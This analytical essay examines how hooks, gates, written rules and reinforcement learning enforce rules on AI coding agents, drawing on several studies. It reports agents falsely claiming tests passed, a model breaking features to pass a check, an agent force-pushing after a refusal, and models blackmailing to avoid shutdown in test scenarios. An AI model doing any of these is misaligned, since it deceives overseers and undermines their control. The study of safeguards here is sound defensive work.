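Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a hook that stops Claude from deleting whole folders:

1. Claude requests the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it.
2. Before running the command, Claude Code looks for hooks that apply. This one covers shell commands that use `rm`.
3. Claude Code starts the hook's script and sends it the details of the request, including the full command.
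4. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command and prints a decision to deny it, with a reason.
5. Claude Code does not run the command, and gives Claude the reason instead.

Claude then chooses what to do, but the folder is still there. If the command had been `rm file.txt`, which deletes a single file, the script would have ended without printing anything. That wouldn't have approved the command, because Claude Code would still have applied its usual permission rules and might have asked the user.

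The model makes no decision between its request and the refusal, so the result doesn't depend on the model or the length of the session. A gate can also sit outside the harness. Dhuri put one in front of a simulated service, and it blocked all 11 forbidden requests.

Hooks that only add text, like Spence's reminders, can't block an action. Van der Lee writes that, as a rule of thumb, a hook that runs before an action can usually block or change it, but one that runs afterwards can't undo it. To enforce "never push directly to main", a developer therefore needs a hook that runs before each command and can block it.

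### Hooks that let everything through

A hook's script reports its decision through the text it prints and its exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and 1 means a general failure, but in Claude Code an exit code of 1 normally doesn't block the action.

| What the script does before a tool call | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Returns 0 and prints nothing | Applies its usual permission rules |
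| Returns 0 and prints a valid decision to deny | Blocks the call |
| Returns 2 | Blocks the call |
| Returns 1 or another code, without a valid decision | Shows an error but doesn't block the call |
| Fails to start or runs out of time | Doesn't block the call |

Some published hooks don't block the action they are meant to block. Yurukusa's *Your CLAUDE.md Rules Aren't Being Enforced. Here's What Actually Works* describes a user who spent about $30 because Claude ignored a rule about using cheap models for bulk work. The post offers a hook to prevent this, but the script exits with code 1. Under Anthropic's current rules, Claude Code would show an error and still let Claude save the code that uses an expensive model. The script also seems to check the wrong part of the request, so it would probably never detect a violation.

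The hook scripts in *What Actually Anchors an AI Coding Agent* correctly exit with code 2 to block an action, but they print their reasons to standard output. Claude receives only standard error when a hook exits with that code, so these hooks would block an action without telling Claude why.

One of them, which is supposed to stop Claude from saving Python code that fails a linter, has a further fault. When Claude edits an existing file, the script checks the copy on disk, which doesn't include the edit yet. An edit that introduced an error would pass, and the hook would block the next edit, even one that repaired the error.

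*Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) presented a tool for rebuilding applications under "mechanically enforced" rules, but Fawcett later published a correction. The script in the tool's hook had crashed every time it ran. Claude Code treated each crash as a non-blocking error, so the released tool enforced nothing until Fawcett repaired it on September 22, 2026. The blocks reported in the paper were real, but they came from a different hook that Fawcett had used for testing.

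A fault like this is easy to miss, because a hook that never blocks anything looks just like an agent that never breaks the rule. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask the agent to do something harmless that the hook should block. Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code has a setting, `onFailure`, that makes it block the action when a hook fails. It is off by default, so a developer who mistypes the path to a script and doesn't notice the error message gets no protection from the hook.

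Even a working hook covers only the routes its author anticipated, and an agent that can run commands often has others. For a strict ban, Anthropic recommends Claude Code's permission rules over a hook, because the filter that decides which commands a hook examines is approximate. Branch protection is safer than either for pushes to main, because it doesn't depend on how the agent makes the push.

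A well-built check in the right place therefore runs every time, but a script copied from a blog post may not.

### Making the agent try again

An end-of-turn hook runs when the agent is about to stop working. A typical one is a script that runs a linter over the whole project. If the linter finds errors, the script exits with code 2, and Claude Code continues the turn and passes the error message to Claude as the reason. Claude edits the code and tries to finish again, which reruns the script. This loop continues until the linter finds no errors or something else ends it.

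Without a limit, an agent that couldn't fix the errors might never stop. Claude Code therefore marks any turn that a hook has already extended, and the hook can check for the mark and let the agent finish. The end-of-turn hooks in *What Actually Anchors an AI Coding Agent* do this, as does ctxgrd, a tool for checking agents' work, so the agent gets one attempt at a repair and the turn then ends even if the check still fails. ctxgrd leaves remaining failures to the user and to a second gate that runs when someone commits the code.

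Claude Code also limits how many times in a row hooks can extend a turn. After eight extensions, it overrides the next one and ends the turn, but the count resets whenever Claude uses a tool. The limit therefore stops an agent that keeps replying without doing anything, but an agent that edits a file before each attempt might never reach it. A developer who wants to cap the number of attempts has to make the script count them.

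Asking the model to count its own steps is less reliable than having a program enforce the limit. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared two similar loops in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. One program enforced its step limit, while the other, built on Claude Code, had the limit only in its prompt. The second often exceeded it, and in one phase it took 67 steps when the limit was 30.

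Anthropic excludes end-of-turn hooks from the `onFailure` setting because blocking would send Claude back to work, and Claude can't repair a hook that won't run. There is also an exception to the exit codes: if the script returns 2 and its only output is an error message about a missing file, Claude Code treats the hook as broken and lets the turn end. A test that failed because a file was missing could produce the same message.

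An end-of-turn hook guarantees at most that the agent sees the failure and gets another chance to fix it. A gate on commits or on the server can be stricter because it can keep rejecting the code until the check passes. *From prompt rules to failing tests* tries the same check at the end of the agent's turn, before a commit, and in continuous integration, where a server tests submitted code. A failed test on the server can stop a merge, but it becomes part of a repair loop only if something sends the failure back to the agent.

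### The hooks that Claude seemed to ignore

In April 2026, LatencyKills reported in *Tell HN*, a Hacker News post, that Claude 4.7 was ignoring end-of-turn hooks that had worked with earlier versions. One hook was meant to stop Claude from finishing if it had changed source files without running the tests afterward. When LatencyKills complained, Claude apologized and promised to obey the hooks, but ignored one again a few turns later.

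One reply blamed the script's exit code, which was 0 rather than 2. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, an end-of-turn hook can return 0 and still block by printing a decision in JSON, a standard data format, as LatencyKills's script did.

A better objection, in another reply, was that the JSON was invalid. The message in the script ran over several lines, and JSON doesn't allow unescaped line breaks inside quoted text. When Claude Code can't read a hook's decision, it lets the turn end. But LatencyKills had posted only part of the script and may have added the line breaks to make it readable. Claude had also written earlier in the conversation that the hook was "firing incorrectly", which suggests it had received the hook's message at least once.

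If the message did arrive, the hook may have worked as designed. It can keep the turn from ending and give Claude a reason to continue, but it can't make Claude run the tests. Claude can defend its work and try to stop again, and once the loop reaches a limit, the turn ends without the tests being run. To the user, Claude seems to have ignored the block itself rather than the text that came with it.

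A third reply suggested that Claude might do this because it treats hook messages that arrive as tool output as information rather than instructions. Xu and Wu give a similar explanation of why agents follow outdated context files. Anthropic also warns that when hooks add text to the context, wording that resembles a system command can trigger Claude's defenses against planted instructions, so it advises developers to write plain statements of fact. LatencyKills's message was full of commands in capital letters. The explanation is plausible, but nobody in the discussion tested a calmer version of the message.

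Another user of end-of-turn hooks also found the new model less responsive to them than Claude 4.6, but thought the format for hooks' replies had changed too. Either the new model or a format change could have caused the problem. A member of the Claude Code team asked for an example session to examine, but the discussion contains no diagnosis.

LatencyKills's hook script checked whether Claude had run the tests. A script that ran the tests itself would have detected failures without relying on Claude, though Claude would still have had to fix them.

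### Written rules against a gate

In *A cheap model with a hard gate beats a frontier model*, Warren compared written rules directly with a gate. Warren develops the gate and wanted to know whether a good prompt would do the same job for less. Warren decided in advance what would count as a bad result, to avoid explaining it away later.

The task was to build a small program that evaluates mathematical expressions. In each round, a new Claude Code session added a feature, such as parentheses or variables. The requests stressed a deadline, and a couple of them tempted Claude to take shortcuts, such as skipping slow tests. Warren tried five levels of intervention:

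- a bare request for the feature
- the request plus an instruction to write clean, maintainable code
- explicit rules about the structure of the code
- the rules plus an instruction to check the code against them before finishing
- the rules plus a gate that sent Claude back to fix any violation

The main measure was the share of rounds with an over-complex function, meaning one with cyclomatic complexity above 8. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through code, so it rises with every branch and loop. Claude never saw the tests that checked whether the features worked.

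Warren's first run used only Opus, with ten rounds for each condition. Eight of the ten rounds with the bare request had an over-complex function. None of the rounds with written rules did, so the gate could not improve on them. By the standard set in advance, the gate had no value, and Warren nearly decided to abandon it.

Warren then repeated the test with all five levels and added Sonnet. This time, the same written rules failed in four of ten Opus rounds. Asking for clean code was no better than the bare request, and both left overly complex functions in about 80% to 90% of rounds.

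For the final comparison, Warren ran the three strongest levels six times on each model, for a total of 30 rounds per combination.

| Intervention | Sonnet: rounds with an over-complex function | Sonnet: cost per round | Opus: rounds with an over-complex function | Opus: cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 47% | $0.15 | 27% | $0.28 |
| Rules and self-review | 47% | $0.18 | 10% | $0.31 |
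| Rules and gate | 3% | $0.20 | 0% | $0.46 |

The low figures for the gate are not surprising because, as Warren acknowledges, the same program enforced the limit and measured the result. The more useful findings are how often the written rules failed without the gate, and that Sonnet could satisfy the gate while passing all the feature tests.

The thirty rounds also provide less evidence than thirty independent rounds would, because each run built on its own earlier code. A function that became too complex in the second round might still have been there in the fifth. The 27% for Opus represents eight rounds, which could all have come from two of the six runs.

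Clustering of this kind would help explain the misleading first result. If every round had an independent 27% chance of a violation, the chance of ten clean rounds would be:

0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.04

But if a third of runs went wrong and the rest stayed clean throughout, two runs would both be clean 44% of the time. Warren concluded that such tests should be run more than once, and the number of separate runs matters more than the number of rounds.

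Sonnet with the gate cost less per round than Opus with written rules, and it broke the limit less often. Compared with written rules alone, the gate cost about 11 cents for each bad round it prevented on Sonnet and 67 cents on Opus. Warren withdrew an earlier claim that the gate makes a capable agent write better code and now recommends it mainly to teams that run many cheap agents with little supervision. Warren says a careful developer working with Opus and good instructions mostly doesn't need it.

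This was one small, tidy task, and Warren would want to try a messier one before relying on the exact percentages. The post also doesn't give the model versions, so newer models may do better with written rules. A team that switched from Opus to Sonnet because of this result would be assuming that Sonnet is equally good at everything the gate doesn't measure.

### When written rules work

Gillen reports in *From prompt rules to failing tests* that current models are good at following rules stated in the context file, and better than Warren's results suggest. With the previous generation of models, the same file failed almost every time. Gillen had set out to show that such rules don't work, and ran a few hundred sessions with five models from two vendors, with and without checks. The import rule in the worked example keeps code that handles web requests from using code that stores data.

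The instructions had not changed, so the difference between model generations supports the argument that the cause lies in the model. It also means that a developer who built a check for an older model may now get much the same result from a one-sentence instruction.

Gillen's results may look better than Warren's because the rules were of different types. An agent can see that it is breaking an import rule in the line it is writing, but it has to keep track of complexity as it builds up over many edits. This is only a guess, since the models may also have differed.

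Gillen still recommends checks, partly because in the sessions where agents did break a rule, their code passed every functional test and the agents mentioned no problem in their closing summaries. Gillen suggests starting with the instruction and adding checks for the boundaries that matter most. If a check then fires often, the rule should go back into the context file so the agent gets it right the first time.

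### What an agent can repair

A gate is useful only if the model is skilled enough to do what the gate requires. Warren also tested Haiku, the smallest Claude model. With written rules alone, 93% of its rounds had an overly complex function. The gate reduced this to 3%, but the feature tests then passed only 90% of the time. Haiku apparently couldn't always simplify the code enough to pass the gate without breaking a feature. Warren doesn't give Haiku's pass rate without the gate, so it isn't clear how many of these failures the gate caused.

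Haiku also needed 24 extra attempts over the 30 rounds, which raised its total cost to $6.40. Sonnet cost $6.09 and broke no features. On this task, Sonnet was the cheapest model that could reliably do what the gate required.

Fawcett found a similar limit. Hooks got a weaker model to build an application in the prescribed order, but the model still couldn't work out the cause of an unfamiliar failure. This happened in all three trials, although they all used the same test case.

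Whether agents comply also depends on the repair they are asked to make. Yang and colleagues found that agents nearly always ran a required check when told they had skipped it, but rarely withdrew a contribution that the project banned when asked to. A gate can keep the banned contribution out of the project, but an agent that won't withdraw it has no other repair to make and may keep trying to submit it.

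More detailed evidence comes from outside coding. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on customer-service agents at a simulated airline. The airline's software carried out any properly written request, even if company policy forbade it, so an agent could cancel a non-refundable booking without an error. Four gates checked each request against the airline's records before it took effect. If a request broke the policy, they refused it and gave the agent a reason.

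The gates raised the share of attempts that GPT-4o mini completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the experiment found almost the same improvement. For GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated that test, and the true gain could be close to zero. Both models are now old.

These gains came mostly from tasks in which a gate blocked something. On those tasks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so it still failed about two thirds of the time. In one task it repeatedly hit the same refusal and failed all five attempts. GPT-5.2's success rate on the tasks where gates blocked it rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. The gates blocked the two models on different sets of tasks, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the results are consistent with the idea that a stronger model recovers better from a refusal.

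Some of the improvement may have come from the reasons given for refusals rather than from the blocking. Reddy and colleagues didn't test refusals without reasons, or a prompt that stated the policy more forcefully. A more forceful prompt probably wouldn't have helped in one task, though, because the agent's mistake was to believe a customer who lied to get a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. The gate relied on the booking record, so the lie didn't affect its check. The agents handled this case correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates, and at most once in 16 without them.

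A gate applies a faulty check as consistently as a correct one. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a request, and it accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals because it blocked changes that the correct solution required. In a separate test at a simulated shop, a programming error made the gates reject requests that the agent had already corrected and that the shop's own software would have accepted, so no repair by the agent could have satisfied them.

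## Rules that cannot be turned into checks, and the cost of guardrails

A script can reliably detect whether an agent ran a forbidden command, but not whether it made the smallest change that would solve a problem. For many other rules, a script can check only something close to what the developer wants. Developers can extend checks to more rules by having a second model judge the work or by using software to translate written rules into scripts, but both methods introduce errors. Checks also take time to run and sometimes block acceptable work.

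### What a script can decide

The easiest rules to check forbid a particular action. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) takes an example from VS Code's agent instructions, which forbid the command `npm run compile`. Sharma's system enforces this by putting a small program named `npm` where the shell will find it before the real one. The program blocks `npm run compile` and passes any other `npm` command to the real `npm`. It would miss an agent that started the same compiler through a different command.

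Many rules about finished code are easy to check in part. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Babysitting the Agent*, gives an example from Zabriskie, the live-music app he was building with Claude. Its dark mode works only if every component uses named colors that the app can swap, but the agent kept writing fixed color codes such as `#1a1a1a`. Meiklejohn added a script that looks for fixed colors and blocks the commit if it finds any. A search for `#` followed by six hexadecimal digits would miss the same color written as `rgb(26, 26, 26)`, or a named color used in the wrong place.

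To check the order of steps, a script needs a record of what has already happened. Meiklejohn's agent once claimed that the local tests had passed when the latest run was an old one from a different branch. A hook now blocks a push unless the test suite has run since the latest commit. If the hook compares only those two times, it would still accept a failed run. A stricter version could record the result and the exact code tested, but it couldn't check whether the tests covered the change.

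Enforcing the order of steps can work very well when the record of progress is accurate. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents simulated office projects in which each step had to be done once, after its prerequisites. A large Qwen3 model completed 38% of projects without an error when it had only the conversation, and 55% when it had an accurate checklist. The figure rose to 84% when software showed the model at each turn what the checklist implied, and to 98% when the software also blocked actions that broke the rules.

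On another benchmark, the agent had to recognize from free text when a task was due. Enforcing the software's judgment made a smaller model perform worse than it did with no help.

Rules that call for judgment are the hardest to check. For "make the smallest change that fixes the bug", a script can count the changed lines and reject any change over, say, 50. But the smallest correct fix may take 200 lines, and a 10-line change may include eight unnecessary ones. For "say when you are unsure", a script can search the agent's message for "I'm not sure", but the presence or absence of that phrase doesn't show whether the agent had reason to be unsure.

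The share of rules that need judgment depends on where the rules come from. Of the 788 checks in Sharma's experiment, 93 (12%) needed a model's judgment. The rules came partly from linter settings and test configurations, so they were probably easier to check than most. Voria and colleagues studied rules that developers had written for agents, and got valid scripts for only about a third of the concrete ones.

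### Passing the tests and missing the purpose

In early May 2026, Meiklejohn's agent redesigned Zabriskie's festival pages. The code compiled, 543 tests passed with no failures, and the screenshots looked fine. On the live site, the banner was a solid black rectangle, the cards on the index page did not respond to clicks, and much of the layout did not match the design. Completing the redesign took five more pull requests.

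A script could have caught some of this. The banner was black because the code produced an invalid color, and the cards didn't work because a reused component dropped the action attached to them. Tests could have checked that the color was valid and that clicking a card opened a page, but the test suite evidently did neither. Only the layout needed someone to compare the page with the design. Much of the difficulty was therefore in anticipating what could go wrong rather than in writing the checks.

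An agent can also undermine the purpose of its work to pass a check, as Haiku apparently did when it broke features to meet Warren's complexity limit.

Having a model write the tests may not close these gaps. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, built 40 small programming tasks, each with one question that the requirement left open. For example, a request to find the smallest number in a list doesn't say whether the program may reorder the list. Three models wrote 600 test suites. In 42.7% of them, no test distinguished between the two possible answers, so a program would pass with either one.

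Mitsui's remedy is to have a model list the open questions and, for each one, write two throwaway programs that answer it differently. The software then looks for an input on which the programs give different results. The developer picks the result they want, and that becomes a test. This produced a test of the intended question for 85% of the tasks with one model and 90% with another. The method can turn a judgment into a check only after a person has made the judgment. The tasks were also single functions, far simpler than a festival page.

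### A second model as the judge

A second model can assess rules that a script can't. Sharma uses one for a VS Code rule that components must not use each other's storage keys, because applying it requires knowing which component each key belongs to. Since the second model may be wrong, it issues warnings rather than blocks, so the system again relies on the agent to follow these rules.

Model judges can make basic errors. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared a model judge with a scripted checker on the actions of customer-service agents at a simulated airline and shop. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disagreed with the checker on 77 of 159 actions. The researchers checked these disagreements against the records where they could, and found that the judge had made factual mistakes in 30 cases. In four of them, it ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation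 deadline.

The checker was wrong in three cases, and one remained unresolved. The other 43 depended on how to read the policy, for example whether one "yes" from a customer could cover several changes. The sample deliberately included many suspected violations, so these are not typical error rates, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

Asking a model judge a narrower question may help. Zhou and colleagues gave one a prepared description of what counted as following each rule, and let it answer that there wasn't enough evidence. It judged 45 of 48 pieces of work correctly, but the test covered only six rules.

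Sharma also tried a model critic, Claude Opus 4.5, that reviewed each patch against the whole context file and sent comments back to the agent. The critic seems to have made things worse, since only 50.3% of the final patches (151 of 300) followed every rule, compared with 67.0% when the agent had the file but no critic. But the paper reports the same count, and the same average of 1.01 violations, for the critic's own assessment of those patches. One set of figures may have been copied from the other by mistake, so the comparison is unreliable.

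### Translating written rules into scripts

Another way to cover more rules is to have a model write the scripts. Sharma generated checks from context files for 12 Python projects and tested them on 300 real bugs. The agent's final patch broke no rule in 88.3% of tasks with the checks, up from 67.0% with the file alone. As with Warren's gate, the same checks guided the agent and measured the result, so some of this improvement was guaranteed. The agent also fixed more of the bugs with the checks (57.3%) than without them (53.0%), a difference unlikely to be chance.

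However, when people reviewed a sample of the violations that the generated checks had reported in the projects' existing code, only 82.8% were real. Sharma also chose to interpret ambiguous rules strictly, arguing that developers can correct a false alarm, whereas missed violations build up unseen. For example, the rule "Use pnpm" blocks three rival package installers everywhere, even if the developer had only one folder in mind.

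A badly translated rule can also stop an agent from working at all. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from their airline's and shop's policies. The shop's policy required the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. Some of the model's versions of this rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that did the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past that step.

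Structural defects appeared in 36.7% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13.2% of the 53 for the shop. A simple program found the defects by comparing each rule with the list of available tools, then repaired or rejected the faulty rules. In a separate extraction without these safeguards, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could never have worked.

That program cannot check whether a rule matches the policy's meaning. In an earlier trial at a simulated phone company, the policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The extracted rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rule on old conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs. A developer could test a new hook the same way, by running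 it over past session logs to see what it would have blocked.

With the repaired rules, the share of the airline agent's record changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the shop agent's share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. These results were measured with a separate set of handwritten rules, so they are less circular than Sharma's. But a customer-service agent has only a few tools, and most questions about what it may do can be settled from company records. A coding agent can run almost any command, which makes its rules harder to translate and verify.

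Zhou and colleagues start from users' corrections instead of policy documents. An earlier version of their paper, *Getting Better at Working With You* (2026), called the system TRACE and presented it as a way to turn corrections into checks that an agent must pass. The current version, TellOnce, writes a script only for very simple rules, such as a word limit. It sends other rules to a model judge, or leaves them as text if it can't produce a reliable check.

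In a test on 31 rules, the system correctly declined to write checks for the 19 that could not be reliably judged from the evidence available while the agent worked. Eight of the other 12, or about a quarter of all the rules, got a check that passed every trial case.

Enforcement also stops after three requests for revision, when the agent's answer goes out with any remaining violation on record. On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of broken preferences was 55.5% with the rules as text and 39.2% with the full system. This improvement may be overstated because GPT-6 Luna both ran the checks and scored the results. If it misinterpreted a preference, it could approve the same mistake twice.

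### Fifty-two guardrails in two weeks

In the two weeks before the festival post, Meiklejohn added 52 guardrails, each in response to something the agent had just done. He also kept a database of its notable failures.

| | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 22 | 34 |
| Agent claimed that something worked when it didn't | 11 (50%) | 16 (47%) |
| High-severity incidents | 9 | 11 |

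Meiklejohn concludes that each hook works for the failure it was written for, but that the agent then fails in another way. He still has to click through every feature himself.

The rise from 22 to 34 incidents is weak evidence that the guardrails failed. Meiklejohn doesn't say how much work the agent did, and a 55% increase in work would explain the whole rise. He also chose which incidents to log, and he may have become less tolerant. Even if the work and the logging stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven, assuming incidents occurred independently at a constant rate.

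The share of false claims is more informative because it doesn't depend on the amount of work. It hardly changed, but Meiklejohn doesn't say how many guardrails were aimed at false claims. Some guardrails couldn't block the agent. For example, a pull-request template told the agent to confirm that it had attached a screenshot, and the agent ignored both the original wording and a stricter one.

The two weeks covered four model configurations: Opus 4.6 with two context sizes, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Meiklejohn says the pattern was the same in all of them but doesn't give separate figures for each. This suggests switching between these models didn't solve the problem, but all four configurations used Claude models that are now old.

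Meiklejohn's account seems to support the premise that other failures follow when one is blocked, but that can happen in two ways. A block may push an agent into a new failure, as when Claude responded to Git's refusal with a plain force push. Or it may prevent one failure and leave others that would have happened anyway. Most of his examples seem to be of the second kind, since a ban on color codes gives an agent no reason to build cards that don't respond to clicks. If so, his hooks did prevent failures, but many others remained.

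### Seven patterns and 84 hooks

Crosley, in *What Actually Breaks When You Run AI Agents Unsupervised*, is much more optimistic. He reports running Claude Code with 84 hooks over nine months and more than 500 sessions. He identifies seven patterns among the failures that needed human intervention, such as claiming that tests pass without running them, or perfecting one component while breaking the code around it. He says they account for 94% of those failures and that each has a scripted fix. He thinks the unreliable part is the system that accepts unverified work, not the model.

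The 94% is the share of failures that fit one of seven labels, not the share that the scripts prevent. Crosley assigned the labels alone, and doesn't report the total number of failures or compare sessions with and without the hooks. The shares for the seven labels add up to 100% rather than 94%, although they may be shares of the labeled failures only.

Crosley also argues that agents fail in the same ways whatever the model. If that is right, a weakness shared by companies' training methods would explain it at least as well as a weakness in users' tooling.

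The scripts Crosley publishes mostly check what the agent writes in its report. One tries to catch an agent that hasn't run its tests by looking for text such as "14 passed" or "0 failed", so it would accept his own example of an invented result, "14 tests passed, 0 failed". The script also blocks phrases such as "should pass", so it would stop an agent that honestly said it couldn't run the tests but thought they should pass. This conflicts with asking the agent to say when it is unsure.

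Another script accepts the words "Review", "Evaluate", "Refine" and "Zoom Out" as evidence that the agent took those steps. A third is supposed to warn the agent when other files import the one it has edited, but it searches for the full file name, such as `utils.py`, so it misses ordinary Python imports such as `import utils`.

Crosley's list also includes a program that reruns the tests after the agent says they pass, which is a much better check because it doesn't depend on the agent's report. His hooks against specific actions are more convincing too. In *Every Hook Is a Scar*, Crosley says that every hook followed an incident and that each failure happened only once. One hook blocks destructive requests to the internet company Cloudflare unless someone supplies a passphrase. A hook can plausibly prevent a repeat of such a specific mistake, as Meiklejohn also found.

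Anthropic can retrain its models, but it still uses many checks of this kind. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny as saying that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by a person. Cherny lists lint rules, tests, automated reviews and daily runs of programs that search for crashes. Claude runs some of these, so Anthropic's tooling relies partly on a model's judgment.

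### What a gate costs

In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, Meiklejohn (2026) explains why he removed his most elaborate gate in April 2026. Each pull request needed a permit listing which files it could change, how risky it was and which tests supported it. Riskier changes also needed proof that those tests had passed. The proof expired whenever the agent merged main into its branch, which could happen five or six times in a busy week. Each time, the agent had to rerun tests that the server would run again anyway.

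The gate failed in four of the last hundred test-server runs, and each time the ordinary tests also failed for the same reason. It never caught a change outside the permitted files, perhaps because the author of a change also wrote its permit and could ask for a broad one. A week earlier, according to Meiklejohn (2026) in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, every page of the app went blank during a live concert, and the gate blocked the rollback. He had to restore the older version directly through the hosting service.

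Meiklejohn proposes judging a gate by what it catches that other checks miss, and by whether that is worth the cost. In symbols, a gate is worth keeping if:

*p* × *L* > *c* + *f* × *D*

Here *p* is the share of changes with a failure that only this gate would catch, *L* is the cost of missing such a failure, *c* is the cost of running the gate on a change, *f* is the share of changes it wrongly blocks, and *D* is the cost of each wrongful block.

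In 100 runs, there was no failure that only the permit gate caught, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even at 3%, and with no wrongful blocks, the gate would be worthwhile only if the harm from a missed failure were more than 33 times the burden of running the gate once. A deleted database would be harmful enough, but an edit to the wrong file usually wouldn't be.

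The time that guardrails add varies widely. Crosley estimates that his hooks add about 0.2 seconds to each tool call, plus a full test run for each completed piece of work. Sharma's checks increased the average time per task by 29%.

Guardrails can do far more harm when they block legitimate actions. Yu and colleagues tested rules that stopped agents from acting on any person, link or file that the user had not named. In a simulated Slack workspace, the rules cut the success rate of planted attacks from 70.5% to zero, but also cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many legitimate requests, such as summarizing an article a colleague had posted, required the agent to follow links it found while reading. On travel bookings, where users usually name what they want, similar rules lowered the completion rate only from 75% to 70%.

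The premise that checks are less of a burden than the failures they prevent therefore holds best for low-effort, specific checks on damaging mistakes, such as branch protection. The premise that developers can write the rules that matter as checks is also strongest there. This second premise is weakest for the most common failure in Meiklejohn's log, the false claim that something works, because a script can test that claim only after someone has specified what "works" means for the feature.

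## Training models to follow instructions

Unlike context files, hooks and gates, training changes the model itself, so it could in principle teach the model to follow rules that no script can check. Training may also cause the failures, because the company that trains a model chooses which behavior to reward.

### How training could produce the failure

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For code, the easiest thing to score is whether the tests pass. Scoring whether the agent followed a developer's constraints is harder, because someone has to write a separate check for each constraint.

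If training rewards only passing the tests, it makes an agent more likely to break rules that make passing harder. In a hypothetical case, an agent might pass the tests in 60% of attempts when it follows a rule and 70% when it breaks it. At one point per pass, following the rule earns 0.6 points on average and breaking it earns 0.7. A bonus of more than 0.1 points for following the rule would reverse the incentive. If the rule has no effect on the tests, both choices earn the same reward and the model keeps whatever habit it had.

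This is only a hypothesis. Tang and colleagues offered it as one reason why violated constraints make up a growing share of developers' complaints, and Yang and colleagues used a version of it to explain why agents ignore bans on AI contributions. Neither team examined how the models were trained. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same coding tasks, reward only one copy for following rules, and then compare how well each follows new rules.

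The available evidence is less direct. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes habits that appeared while the team was training its own coding model. The model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal as its only tool. The team added rewards to discourage these habits. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach an agent habits its developers didn't want. But Cursor was already rewarding concise code and good engineering as well as correctness, so a reward based only on tests can't fully explain them.

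*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) investigates a similar question about a different failure, in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. The team considered whether training had accidentally encouraged this, either directly or through training in other skills, or whether the safety training had a gap. They concluded that a gap was largely responsible, since nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. Misalignment also fell during further reinforcement learning, which they took as evidence against faulty rewards.

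That further training used tasks designed to make Claude harmless, so it couldn't show how rewards for coding would affect the model. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on training tasks that encourage cheating.

A gap in the training data could also explain why coding agents break some rules. A model that has seen few examples of an agent giving up a task because of a rule may not do so itself, even if no reward encouraged it to break the rule. More examples should fill the gap, but if the reward favors violations, the model may start breaking rules again as training continues.

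### Turning a rule into a reward

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models to follow instructions that a program can verify. The instructions concerned the text of chat answers, such as how many sentences to write or which words to include. The method has five steps:

1. Take an ordinary request and add one or more constraints, each with a short program that checks it. Avoid constraints that contradict each other.
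2. Have the model answer the request several times. Most runs used 16 answers.
3. Run the checking programs on each answer, and add points for every constraint it satisfies.
4. Compare each answer's score with the average for that request, and adjust the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. Repeat with new requests.

The same steps would work for the rule "never push directly to main". The trainer could set up a project with a bug, put the rule in the project's context file, and run a private server to hold the shared copy of the code. After each attempt, one program would run the tests and another would check the server for changes to main that didn't come through a pull request. The server check would also catch a push hidden inside a script, like the accidental one in Karakun.

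The table shows four possible attempts. Passing the tests earns one point, and so does following the rule. The figures in parentheses compare each score with the average of the four.

| Attempt | Reward for tests only | Reward for tests and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Working fix, pull request | 1 (+0.5) | 2 (+0.75) |
| Working fix, pushed to main | 1 (+0.5) | 1 (−0.25) |
| Broken fix, pull request | 0 (−0.5) | 1 (−0.25) |
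| No action at all | 0 (−0.5) | 1 (−0.25) |

If training rewards a coding agent only for passing tests, it encourages pushing to main as strongly as opening a pull request, even when the instructions forbid pushing to main. When the reward also requires following that rule, training encourages only attempts that pass the tests and open a pull request.

The last row shows a loophole. An agent that does nothing never pushes to main, so it gets the point for the rule. On a bug the model can't fix, doing nothing would score as well as an honest attempt. The trainer could award the point for the rule only when the tests pass, but that wouldn't work for a ban on AI contributions, where the right result is no code. For such a ban, the trainer would have to reward stopping and mix in similar tasks without a ban so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

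The method also works only if some of the model's attempts succeed. *VerIF* (2025) tested two models trained on examples rather than with reinforcement learning. Their success rate on a set of instructions was over 20% higher with 64 tries at each instruction than with one. Reinforcement learning can make such occasional successes more common. Claude used a pull request in some runs of the staged emergency, so training would have successes to build on. But GPT-5.5 refused all 30 requests to withdraw a banned contribution. If every attempt fails in the same way, none scores above average, and the model learns nothing about the rule. The trainer would probably have to start with examples of the right behavior.

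### Results and side effects

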